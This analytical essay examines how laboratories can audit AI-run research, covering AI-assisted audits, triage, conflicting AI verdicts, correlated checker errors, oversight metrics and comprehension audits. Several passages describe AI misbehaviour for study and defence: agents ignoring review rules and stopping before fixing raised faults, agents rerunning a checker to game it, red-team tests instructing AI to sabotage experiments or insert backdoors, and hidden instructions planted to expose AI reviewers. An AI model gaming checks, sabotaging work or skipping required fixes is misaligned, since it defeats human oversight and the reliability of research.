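| Reproduced the selected results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the human-only teams on most tasks, but they found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims). That difference was statistically significant, while the difference in minor errors was not. In later discussion groups, participants from AI-assisted teams said that ChatGPT had sped up their work, but the recorded times showed no significant difference. The 68% in the developer survey also rests on people's own impressions, so there is reason to be cautious about it.

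The trial doesn't show why the assisted teams missed more errors. Teams that sent ChatGPT more prompts found slightly more errors, which is the opposite of what we would expect if relying on it too much were the cause. This comparison is weak, however, because it involves few teams and none of the differences were significant.

The 2024 trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. AI models have become far better at working with code since then, so the 37% figure is a poor guide to what an AI system could reproduce now. The finding on major errors may hold for longer if it arose because people with AI help searched less themselves. A laboratory could test whether this finding still holds by having all its auditors check the same set of old projects, giving AI help to half of them, and comparing what the two groups find.

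### Triage

In triage, an AI checks every project and experts audit the ones that look worst. Experts should then audit fewer sound projects, though triage doesn't shorten any audit.

Suppose 5% of the example laboratory's projects are flawed, and a checker flags 78% of flawed projects and 30% of sound ones. The checker's rates are the averages for the AI auditor that Luo and colleagues tested with full access to logs and code. It would flag about 49 of the week's 150 projects, including about six flawed ones. If the laboratory audited 15 of the flagged projects at random, it would cover 1.8 flawed ones on average, compared with 0.75 if it drew from all 150. Between one and two flawed projects a week would go unflagged, so the laboratory would still need some random audits to find out what the checker misses.

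Checks like these can be very cheap. For *ReproRepo*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 7,553 problems that users reported when trying to reproduce 1,149 machine learning papers. They gave AI agents each paper and its code, without the reports, and asked for a ranked list of problems that a user would probably run into. The agents could read the code but not run it. The best agent cost $1.26 a run, so checking 150 projects a week would cost $189.

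| Best agent's first ten findings, papers from ICLR 2026 | Same problem | Same or related problem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reported problems found | 25.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of papers with at least one found | 59.7% | 89.7% |
| Share of papers with all of them found | 34.8% | 65.6% |

The 89.7% comes from a lenient measure, under which a paper was a success if one finding in ten was related to one real complaint. A finding could count as related even if it named the wrong fault in the right evaluation code. That may be enough for triage, because it sends an expert to the right place, but it isn't enough to replace the expert's search. The agents did best on visible failures such as crashes, whereas in over half of the reported problems the code ran without reporting an error but with the wrong set-up.

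The reported false-alarm rate of 3.5% covers only one kind of mistake. Li and colleagues ran the agents on code whose owners had already fixed a known problem, and counted how often the agents still reported that problem. Every paper in the collection had at least one real complaint against it, so the results don't show how many problems the agents would report in a sound project. GPT-5.5 both powered the best agent and judged whether the findings matched, which may have inflated the agent's score.

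An expert still has to read the checker's findings. Ten findings on each of 150 projects make 1,500 a week, which would take 125 hours to read at five minutes each, more than the laboratory's whole audit budget. A checker that reports every defect may also fail to separate good projects from bad. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* describes a study in which 114 of 135 AI-generated papers had integrity defects. If defects are similarly common in a laboratory's projects, its checker needs to rank them by how much they would change the conclusion, which has been difficult for AI reviewers.

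### First review

An AI first review does more than triage. The AI works through the project, collects evidence for each fault it reports, and passes the list of faults to an expert, who gives the verdict.

*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* (Iversen, Nasri and colleagues) tried this on 100 randomly chosen papers. Their system, AuditOwl, compared each paper's claims with its code, then tried to disprove its own findings. It reported 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers whose code it could retrieve, typically seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. It linked each finding to a place in the paper and in the code, and for about half it included a small program that an expert could run to confirm the finding.

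Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged two incorrect and another ten trivial. At that rate an expert would waste little time on false alarms. But the study doesn't report how many faults AuditOwl missed, so if such a system found no faults in a project, that would be weak evidence that the project is sound.

*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit that kept people in charge at more points. Authors first declared what their code should reproduce and what its limits were. An AI agent checked the code against those declarations and recorded separately whether it had reproduced a result and whether the authors needed to explain or repair something. Human reviewers approved each request before it went to the authors and decided whether the response resolved the issue.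 Across 36 papers and 133 tables and figures, they raised 20 issues.

That is about one issue for every two papers, compared with AuditOwl's seven per paper. The two projects looked at different papers and counted different things, but some of the gap probably comes from people deciding that a discrepancy wasn't worth raising. Asking for declarations also removes a common false alarm, in which a checker reports missing code that the authors never claimed to provide. An AI research agent could fill in the same declaration when it hands over its project.

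The mechanical steps of an audit take 4.75 of its eight hours. If an AI system did them and the expert spent one hour confirming its findings, each audit would take 4.25 hours of expert time, and the example laboratory could do 28 a week.

But more audits don't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose the laboratory's auditors performed like the teams in the trial by Brodeur and colleagues, finding 1.70 major errors per audit without AI and 0.74 with it. Fifteen unassisted audits would find about 26 major errors, and 28 assisted ones would find about 21. To find more errors in total, assisted auditors would have to find at least 54% as many per audit as unassisted ones, and in the trial they found 44%. With current AI models, the laboratory's auditors might easily exceed 54%, but the laboratory should measure this before changing its procedure.

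### Letting the AI decide

The best-known evidence in favour of AI verdicts comes from Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, who run a service that pays academics to review draft papers. Inside Higher Ed reports that they took 134 human reviews of 124 papers from many fields and had Anthropic's Claude Opus write a review to match each one. GPT-5.5, from a different company, preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors compared ten of the pairs and preferred the AI review in 87% of their judgements (26 out of 30, if each editor judged all ten). The AI reviews also had higher average ratings in all seven areas assessed, including methods and weaknesses.

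Two things make this result more credible. The human reviewers were well paid, so the AI reviews weren't being compared with the hurried work of volunteers. King also said he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and so for his own service.

Musgrave, a political scientist, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they could tell which review looked more thorough but not whether its criticisms were true. A review that invented a serious flaw might well have beaten one that correctly found none. He also points out that the judges scored reviews against a fixed list of criteria, which gives an advantage to a reviewer who comments on everything over one who picks out the problem that matters. AI models are known to favour AI-written text, and the study had no test to separate style from substance. It could have had an AI model rewrite the human reviews in its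 own style without changing the criticisms. If judges preferred the rewritten versions to the originals, style would explain at least part of the result.

Some of these criticisms came from a review that Musgrave asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write. He found the review pointed and useful, and called the economic argument for machine reviewing "close to irrefutable", but he still doesn't accept machine reviewing as a substitute for human judgement. For audits, the most important gap is that nobody counted how many real errors each review found. Ten pairs of reviews are also too few to settle much, even about preference.

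### Two thousand papers and 242 conflicts

The largest trial of AI verdicts so far took place in July and August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to have their coding agents try to reproduce papers accepted for ICML 2026 and to publish a record of each attempt, called a logbook. According to a published summary of Abid's post on the company's blog, *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks in 19 days, covering 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

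| Result | Papers | Share of the 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | about 510 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from separate teams | 242 | 11% |

The rows overlap because one paper can have both verified and falsified claims. The 23% doesn't mean that 23% of the papers are wrong. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the agents' guide, required them to attempt a reproduction even when no official code or data existed, and to label a test "toy" if they had to scale it down. When an agent has to implement a method from its description, a failure may be due to the agent's mistake. The drive found real faults, including a flawed theorem, and some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Later review disproved some of the claimed falsifications.

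The AI model GLM-5.2 judged every logbook, and some of its verdicts conflicted. In a reply to a post by ProCreations, a participant who reported coming second, an unnamed commenter explained how the conflicts arose. The commenter recounted the public records and found 405 claims, in 240 papers, with both a "verified" and a "falsified" verdict. This is one person's unchecked count, but the number of papers is close to the official 242.

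In one case, two participants tested a mathematical result that explicitly covered values of a quantity up to and including 2/3. One found that the result failed at 2/3. The other tested mostly lower values, where it held, and attributed a failure at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge accepted both logbooks because each supported its own conclusion. According to the reply, the verdict field describes the logbook rather than the paper.

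The scoring may have made this worse. By the same account, a verified or falsified claim earned two points, a toy result earned one and an inconclusive result earned none. It was sensible to reward falsification as highly as verification, because that removes the pressure to agree with a paper, but giving nothing for an inconclusive result pushes participants towards a definite answer. The two leaders each submitted over 350 logbooks in 19 days, or about 100 judged claims a day, so they can't have examined most of the claims closely.

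So far nobody has the job of settling the conflicts. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026) says that staff would read logbooks to confirm the prize winners and that verdicts were frozen when the challenge closed, but it describes no procedure for resolving contradictory verdicts. More AI runs wouldn't have settled the case above, which needs someone who understands what the result covers. At two hours per paper, an expert would need 484 hours to check all 242 papers, or four weeks of the example laboratory's audit budget. That would be a reasonable use of expert time, since the conflicts show where to look. But papers on which all the agents agreed could still be wrong, and a paper that only one team attempted couldn't produce a conflict between teams.

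Full-scale reruns would leave fewer doubtful cases, but they cost far more. Huxiu's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) reports that a group called SAI ran an automated check of the 168 ICML 2026 papers chosen for talks. SAI completed 105 reproductions, and only eight of them confirmed more than 80% of the paper's claims. Missing files, broken code and unavailable models caused many of the failures. The median cost of fully reproducing a paper was about $8,900, compared with $800 for an eight-hour audit of one of the example laboratory's projects, and 17 papers would cost over $100,000 each. At the median cost, rerunning all of the laboratory's projects would cost over $1.3 million a week.

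### When two checkers miss the same fault

Adding a second AI checker helps a laboratory only if it catches some faults that the first one misses. If each checker misses 30% of faults and their misses are independent, only 9% of faults get past both (0.3 × 0.3). The figure stays at 30% if they always miss the same faults.

Most pairs will fall somewhere in between. If each checker misses a share m of faults and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

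m² + r × m × (1 − m)

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 18% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

If 30 of the example laboratory's 150 weekly projects are faulty, two checkers would both miss between three and nine of them, depending only on how much their errors overlap. With a third checker, all three would miss 2.7% of the faulty projects if their errors were independent, and 30% if they always missed the same ones.

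The laboratory also has to decide what to do when the two checkers disagree. Suppose each one catches 70% of faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound projects, and their errors are independent. Sending a project to an expert when either checker flags it would catch 91% of faults, but would also send 19% of sound projects. Sending it only when both flag it would reduce that 19% to 1%, but would catch only 49% of faults.

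In Litvak's test of AI reviewers on psychology papers, the best system missed 29 planted errors, but only seven were missed by every system, so the systems often missed different errors. All seven were deletions, which suggests that different AI systems may catch visible mistakes that the others miss but still share a tendency to overlook omissions, such as a missing baseline.

Errors probably overlap most when the same model does the research and the checking. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, who says "we have really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first one produced. Astra is a model that OpenAI was using internally before its public release. If the first copy treats a comparison as fair, a second copy with the same information will probably do the same. Checkers that work from the same incomplete files, or follow the same checklist,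 can also share errors even if different companies built them.

A human reviewer may not be independent of AI either. According to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*, one AI conference in 2025 found that 21% of its reviews were probably AI-generated. ICML hid instructions in papers that would make an AI model include telltale phrases in its review, and caught about 2% of authors breaking its ban on AI reviewing. A laboratory that pairs an AI review with one from a human reviewer may sometimes get two AI reviews.

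A combination of checks is safer when they can't all fail for the same reason. Counting jobs in the computing platform's records and rerunning an experiment with new seeds don't depend on any AI model's assessment. An expert who notes a missing comparison before reading the AI review adds more than a third AI reviewer would.

### Should an expert still look?

Some people would drop human inspection altogether. Newman and colleagues cite researchers who have declared "the end of code review" and a software company, StrongDM, that tells its agents that humans must not review code. By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes security advice, and Debian, a free operating system, require a person to review every change.

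Several arguments support dropping human inspection. Human reviewers missed about 70% of the major errors in the BMJ trial, they tire, and their reviews cost much more than an AI's. Musgrave points out that an AI model checks the last page and the table captions as thoroughly as the opening. Many researchers have already stopped inspecting AI-written work. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, whom Bodkin and colleagues also quote, says he barely looks at raw code any more. Where people inspect work only superficially, replacing them with an AI checker might catch more faults.

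Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is "meaningless". Under their proposal, auditors may use AI to find and learn about relevant material, but must be able to justify their conclusions from their own understanding. They also note that no frontier AI laboratory is known to use scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI with AI) in production. No one has yet demonstrated a complete argument that technical safeguards make a possibly untrustworthy AI system safe to use.

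The two sides partly disagree about what review is for. If it is for catching faults, an experiment with planted errors could show which reviewer catches more. But a better AI checker doesn't help if review is meant to ensure that someone understands the research and takes responsibility for it, because the checker's catch rate doesn't measure what people know. A human auditor who signs an AI review without understanding it doesn't serve that purpose either.

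The choice also depends on what would happen without the AI. The example laboratory can't audit 135 of its projects each week, so AI verdicts on those projects wouldn't replace any expert's work. Brodeur and colleagues similarly argue that the 37% result from their AI-led teams could be useful where a human check isn't feasible. For the few projects that will change the next large model, an AI verdict would replace an expert's, and neither King and Worthington's preferences nor the ICML drive's contested verdicts come close to showing that it would be as good.

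King and Worthington suggest an arrangement that could suit the projects in between. The author submits the paper with an AI review, generated from the journal's published prompt, and a reply to each criticism. An editor reads all three, runs another AI review with private prompts, and calls in a human reviewer only if necessary. The private prompts matter because an author who can rerun the official review freely can keep revising until it contains no criticisms. An AI research agent could repeat this cycle hundreds of times overnight, so the example laboratory would have to keep its final checker where its agents can't query it.

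## Testing whether human review still works and slowing research when it does not

A laboratory can keep all its review procedures while its reviewers miss more and more errors. Managers, regulators and outside evaluators can ask for six measures that help show whether this is happening. Any of these measures can mislead, by looking healthy when review has failed or alarming when it still works.

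| Measure | Bad reading | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work reviewed | The share falls, or is lowest for the work with the most at stake | A click on "approve" counts as much as a day's audit |
| Review time | Auditors spend fewer hours per project while projects grow | A long wait in a queue can look like careful reading |
| Comments per thousand lines | The rate keeps falling with no obvious cause | Automatically generated lines lower it, and trivial comments raise it |
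| Approvals without comment | The share grows, especially for large changes | Good work may need no comment |
| Catch rate on planted errors | Auditors miss most of them, or catch fewer than before | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| Faults found only later | Serious faults keep turning up in work that passed review | Faults stay hidden if nobody re-examines old work |

### Reviews, hours and comments

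The share of work reviewed depends on what counts as a review. Bodkin and colleagues' study of open-source AI projects counted a change as reviewed if one person other than its author left a formal review within eight weeks. By that standard, people reviewed most changes. But a person had commented on a specific line in only 3% to 7% of merged changes from accounts that submit in bulk, and 20% to 26% of those from other accounts. An outside judge should ask for both measures. For research, the judge should ask how many projects had a full audit and how many had only someone's approval.

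The time work spends waiting for review is a poor measure of how long reviewers spend reading it. Yu and colleagues found that waits grew while the number of comments fell. A manager who saw only the longer waits might have concluded that reviewers were taking more care.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring reading time directly, with software that classifies what researchers are doing on their screens. The software would report the share of time they spend on tasks such as reviewing AI output. But it would miss thinking done away from the computer, couldn't measure mental effort, and would raise privacy concerns.

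The number of comments per thousand lines can fall even when reviewers behave the same way, and this may have happened in the open-source projects. If a 1,000-line change receives four comments and an agent adds 3,000 lines of generated settings to it, the same four comments give a rate of one per thousand lines instead of four.

Approvals are hard to interpret because the work itself may have improved. Yu and colleagues argue that the changes in their study weren't getting easier to review, since the median change stayed the same size, but size is a weak guide to difficulty.

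These four measures are also easy to manipulate. Newman and colleagues warn that targets for lines of code, review speed or the number of pull requests can distort behaviour, and that AI makes such targets trivial to game. Comment counts are also easy to inflate, since an AI model can write 20 plausible comments in seconds. A laboratory should therefore use these figures to decide where to investigate, and avoid tying pay to them.

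Bodkin and colleagues suggest further signs that auditors could look for in transcripts of people's work with agents, such as how specific people's instructions are, how often they question or correct the agent, how long they inspect its output, and how much they revise its documentation. Most of these measures need internal data, and nobody has piloted them.

### Planted errors and faults found later

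Planted errors give more direct evidence. In one version, which Chan and colleagues call oversight red-teaming, a company makes a sealed-off copy of its research system and instructs an AI system inside it to sabotage experiments, manipulate results or insert backdoors (hidden weaknesses that someone can exploit later). The company then reports the percentage of these actions that its checks detected, overall and for each kind of task.

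This tests whether the checks would stop deliberate sabotage, but not how often an AI system would attempt it unprompted. The copy may also be less realistic than the real system. The laboratory should also plant honest mistakes, such as an untuned baseline, to test whether the checks catch ordinary errors. It should count false alarms on sound projects as well.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors auditors catch. If auditors catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. At three planted projects a week, the example laboratory would need seven weeks to get even that estimate. To detect a fall from 60% to 40% reliably, it would need about 100 planted errors before the fall and another 100 after it. Planted flagged actions would provide enough data much sooner, but they would be weak evidence of how well people audit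 whole projects.

Chan and colleagues also propose oversight effectiveness retrospectives, which look back at what review missed. A company takes random samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests, analyses of experiments and logs of how a training run was monitored. For each item, it records:

- whether a person reviewed it, how thoroughly, and with how much help from AI
- what defects it had and how serious they were
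- whether somebody found each defect during review, after review but before use, or after use.

The company then reports the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, sorted by severity. Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than their other main measures of oversight.

Suppose the example laboratory's auditors found 12 faults in the projects they audited in one quarter, and eight more came to light later. The auditors caught 60% of the known faults, but if ten others remain undiscovered, their true catch rate is 40%. The laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by having different auditors re-examine some of the projects that passed.

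Discovery times have a similar problem. Any fault already found in last month's work was found within about a month, so faults in recent work always seem to be found quickly. A fair comparison would assess each quarter's projects at the same age, such as six months after completion.

Audited projects may also have more known faults than unaudited ones, because the laboratory chose the riskiest projects to audit and examined them more closely. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, and that companies may disagree about what counts as a review.

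Companies have reasons to keep bad results private. Before anyone has seen the results, the company and an outside judge should therefore agree on which measures the company will hand over. If the figures are too sensitive to publish, the company could share them with its outside auditors in confidence.

### How a comprehension audit works

None of these measures shows whether anybody understands the research. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this in six stages.

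| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Auditor onboarding | Auditors learn the organisation's systems, methods and standards |
| Auditor monitoring | They follow code changes, experiments and upcoming releases, and watch for signs of falling attention |
| Audit selection | They choose pieces of work by importance, risk or chance, within a fixed budget |
| Conducting the audit | They study the work, question the team, grade its understanding and write a report |
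| Audit response | The team can request corrections or appeal, and must fix any serious gaps in its understanding |
| Strategic updates | Auditors report trends, compare their grading and recommend changes to the research process |

The depth of understanding that a team must show depends on the subject:

- **Deep understanding** of the design, how the code behaves, and how the team made its decisions.
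- **Familiarity** with the key findings and the analysis of the results.
- **Limited understanding** of what happens inside the AI model. The team doesn't have to explain more about this than experts in the field generally can.

The auditors prepare without telling the team, by reading the code, experimental design, results and records of past decisions. If they decide to hold a meeting, the organisation chooses who will attend, though the auditors can also require others who did much of the work to come. The meeting has to take place before the team has time to learn what it didn't already know. If the meeting is delayed beyond that, the work goes on hold until it takes place.

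The meeting resembles a thesis defence and has a time limit, which Bodkin and colleagues suggest setting at 90 minutes. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed during the project. They may use AI tools to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must also say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work.

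At least one person has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect, but nobody has to know everything. If the person who understood some part has left, those who keep building on it must learn it. Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable limit for important systems.

The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it showed adequate understanding throughout, even with minor gaps. It passes conditionally if it fell short in a less important area, and a manager then has to fix the shortfall by a deadline. It fails if it showed a single critical gap, or a pattern of gaps in an important part of the work.

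After a failure, the organisation must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases. The pause lasts until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem, even during an appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases.

Under these rules, the timing of an audit matters. If the near-duplicates team fails after the example laboratory has used the team's filter to train a large model, the laboratory can't release that model. An audit before training would have delayed only the filter.

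### A team can understand flawed research

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented audits, which they drafted with an AI model and then edited. The first concerns a program that runs experiments, scores the resulting models and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. AI agents had written about 70% of its code. The code had passed its automatic tests, people had reviewed every change, and review times were normal.

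The team leader explained the design well, but when an auditor asked what happened to runs that stopped early, the leader wrongly said that the program excluded them. The program replaced their missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody on the team knew whether that had ever happened, and the team failed.

The auditors chose this project because the team's output had tripled while comments per line fell, so Bodkin and colleagues are not quite right that every process measure looked healthy. Even a flawed measure can help auditors decide where to look.

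In the second case, one benchmark score swung by six points. An engineer listed three possible causes, reran the tests with a new seed on a different machine, and reported only the second result. When asked, the engineer couldn't justify leaving out the first result. The team still passed, because the engineer knew what the team had done and could discuss the weakness. The auditors only recommended more rigorous analysis and better tracking of unresolved problems.

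An auditor checking the research itself might well have rejected that report. Similarly, a team that could explain every detail of the near-duplicates filter might pass a comprehension audit even if it had never compared the filter with random removal. Passing doesn't show that the research is correct, so a laboratory would also need ordinary research audits.

### Objections to comprehension audits

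**Feasibility.** One objection is that nobody can fully explain how a modern AI model works. Bodkin and colleagues reply that their standard doesn't require this, and that its requirements are normal in research led by people. This answers the objection, but the standard for code is still demanding. If the average project has 4,000 new lines, staff will need a lot of time to learn how the code behaves in unusual cases, so the audits could slow research considerably even if every team passed.

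Auditors may have conflicts of interest. Internal auditors may face pressure to approve a release on schedule, and outside auditors may depend on the laboratory for money or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose that a review board supervise the auditors. They think the strongest protection would be mandatory outside audits in which the laboratory can't choose its auditor. That would help, but few outside auditors are available now.

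A team could cram by studying its own code once it hears about the audit, or secretly use AI to answer questions. Short notice and unexpected follow-up questions make both harder, and auditors also look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Auditors can fail a team they suspect of cheating. These safeguards may work less well once audits become routine and teams learn what auditors usually ask.

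Managers could push people to hand more work to AI, then blame them for not understanding that work. Bodkin and colleagues respond that the whole team is responsible, that the organisation has to fix the problem, and that a failure must not lead to discipline or a worse performance review. But when a failure delays a major release, colleagues will probably know which team caused it, and these rules can't stop them from blaming that team.

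Laboratories could weaken the audits to keep up with rivals. Bodkin and colleagues think that independent auditors and public reports would make this harder, but that binding rules for all laboratories would work best. They also see Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit independent evaluators as a sign of momentum towards outside scrutiny. Neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work.

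As of early October 2026, no laboratory has reported piloting a comprehension audit, so there is no evidence yet on how well the safeguards work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of 22 audits, with two full-time outside auditors and no binding pauses. The pilot would take about 150 hours of the laboratory's staff time, not counting the work of setting up the auditors' access. It would succeed only if the two auditors, grading separately, agreed on at least 90% of their ratings.

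If the pilot found few gaps, that could mean that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at detecting ignorance. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot couldn't distinguish between the two. An audit could check this by also questioning a few volunteers about another team's project after a short briefing. If they passed too, the test would be too easy.

### What to do when review falls behind

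A laboratory should decide in advance which results would make it slow down, because a bad figure is easy to explain away afterwards. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed limits that its published measures of automation would trigger. The example laboratory might decide to restrict new projects if its auditors catch fewer than half of the planted errors over two quarters.

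It could first try to relieve its reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, about 640 developers reported which practices they had used or seen, and which two had helped most with code review problems.

| Practice | Had used or seen it | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work first | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and decided | 36% | 26% |
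| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require work to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Improve how work reaches suitable reviewers | 26% | 12% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Invest in review tools or processes | 19% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours | 31% | 11% |

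Training sessions got 10%, and meetings or messages about review culture got 3%. These are only opinions about code review, but they suggest starting with the authors, which is also cheaper than hiring auditors.

**Authors should have to check their work first.** In AI-run research, an agent does much of the author's work and may not act on what a check finds. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the Kirgis study, reports that the agents ignored explicit rules about how often to have an AI review their work. They also stopped after spending less than half of their model budget, even though they had not fixed many of the faults that AI reviewers had raised. A person should therefore confirm that the check took place and that the agent fixed the faults. One engineering manager told Newman and colleagues that he asks his team to run an AI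 reviewer before submitting code, then runs it again himself to see whether they did.

Splitting a research project into smaller parts lets the laboratory stop early. If an audit of a small first experiment finds a fatal flaw, the laboratory never has to run or audit the larger one. If the whole project still has to be audited, however, splitting it adds to the total auditing time. In the eight-hour audit described earlier, checking the handover and writing the verdict together take an hour. Splitting the project into two equal parts would repeat that hour, so the two audits would take nine hours in total.

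Under a **cap on projects in progress**, a team can start a new project only when an earlier one has cleared its audit. The cap also determines how long results wait. If the example laboratory allows 30 finished projects to be awaiting or undergoing an audit, and its auditors complete 15 a week, each result takes about two weeks to clear. Allowing 60 would double the wait without producing any more audits.

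Agents could keep running experiments, but nobody could use a result in shared code, training data or a major decision until it had passed an audit. The Carnegie Mellon study of 135 AI-generated papers shows why this might be sensible. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, nine AI systems wrote the papers while working on open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, produced 11 papers without a breach of research integrity, and six systems produced none. These counts are rough because Astra also assessed the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. An audit requirement is hard to enforce, because researchers who have read an unaudited result may start to rely on it.

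The laboratory could also openly accept the risk of using some results without an audit. A named manager should record which results these are, why the laboratory can't wait, and when somebody will look at them again. The record should also estimate the risk. For example, if 5% of the example laboratory's projects are flawed, about seven of the 135 it leaves unaudited each week will be flawed.

### What a cap would cost the example laboratory

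The cost of a cap depends on what it covers and on what the researchers do instead.

| Rule | Projects finished a week | Projects given up | Unaudited projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 150 | 0 | 135 |
| Finish only what the present auditors can audit | 15 | 135 (90%) | 0 |
| The same, with junior engineers doing the mechanical checks | 36 | 114 (76%) | 0 |
| Move 17 of the 48 researchers into auditing | 97 | 53 (35%) | 0 |
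| Cap only the high-stakes projects | 120 | 30 (20%) | 105, all lower-stakes |

The strictest cap would prevent 1,755 projects a quarter. Moving researchers into auditing would prevent far fewer because each person who moves adds five audits a week and removes only about three projects. This assumes that output depends on the number of researchers, and that those who move are qualified and independent enough to audit their colleagues' work. If computing power limits output instead, the agents could keep producing 150 projects a week, and a cap of about 100 would still be necessary.

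The last row assumes that 40 of the week's projects are relevant to the next large model. The laboratory would cut these to ten and audit all of them. It would still run the other 110 projects and audit a random sample of five. It would lose a fifth of its output, but nothing unaudited would affect its next model as long as it also held back the unaudited lower-stakes results.

### The case against slowing down

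Slowing research mostly sacrifices good projects. If 5% of projects are flawed, the 135 lost under the strictest cap would include about 128 sound ones and seven flawed ones. Even if the laboratory would otherwise have used all of them, the cap would be worthwhile only if the average flawed project did more than 19 times as much harm as a sound one does good. A ratio that high is unlikely for small tests, but it could easily hold for a change to the next large model's training data. If 25% of projects were flawed, the required ratio would fall to three.

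Some of the lost research would be about safety. If 30 of the laboratory's 150 weekly projects were safety research, a 90% cut to all research would leave three of them. Chan and colleagues note that faster AI research could bring forward defences and AI's other benefits as well as dangers. But they also suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because its progress is harder to measure. If so, slowing all AI-run research would give safety work and public institutions more time to catch up. A laboratory could reserve some places under the cap for safety projects, but it should still audit them, because a mistaken safety result could lead it to trust a dangerous model.

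A laboratory that slows down alone may also fall behind rivals that don't, including some with weaker review. Its researchers might then have less influence over how the most capable systems are built, and the overall risk could rise. This is a good argument for common rules, but a weaker one for having no limits. There is little evidence on how far a laboratory would fall behind if it gave up a fifth of its projects, and using flawed research can also cause delays, such as having to retrain a model. A laboratory worried about rivals could start by holding back unaudited results, since its agents can keep working and it can audit urgent results first.
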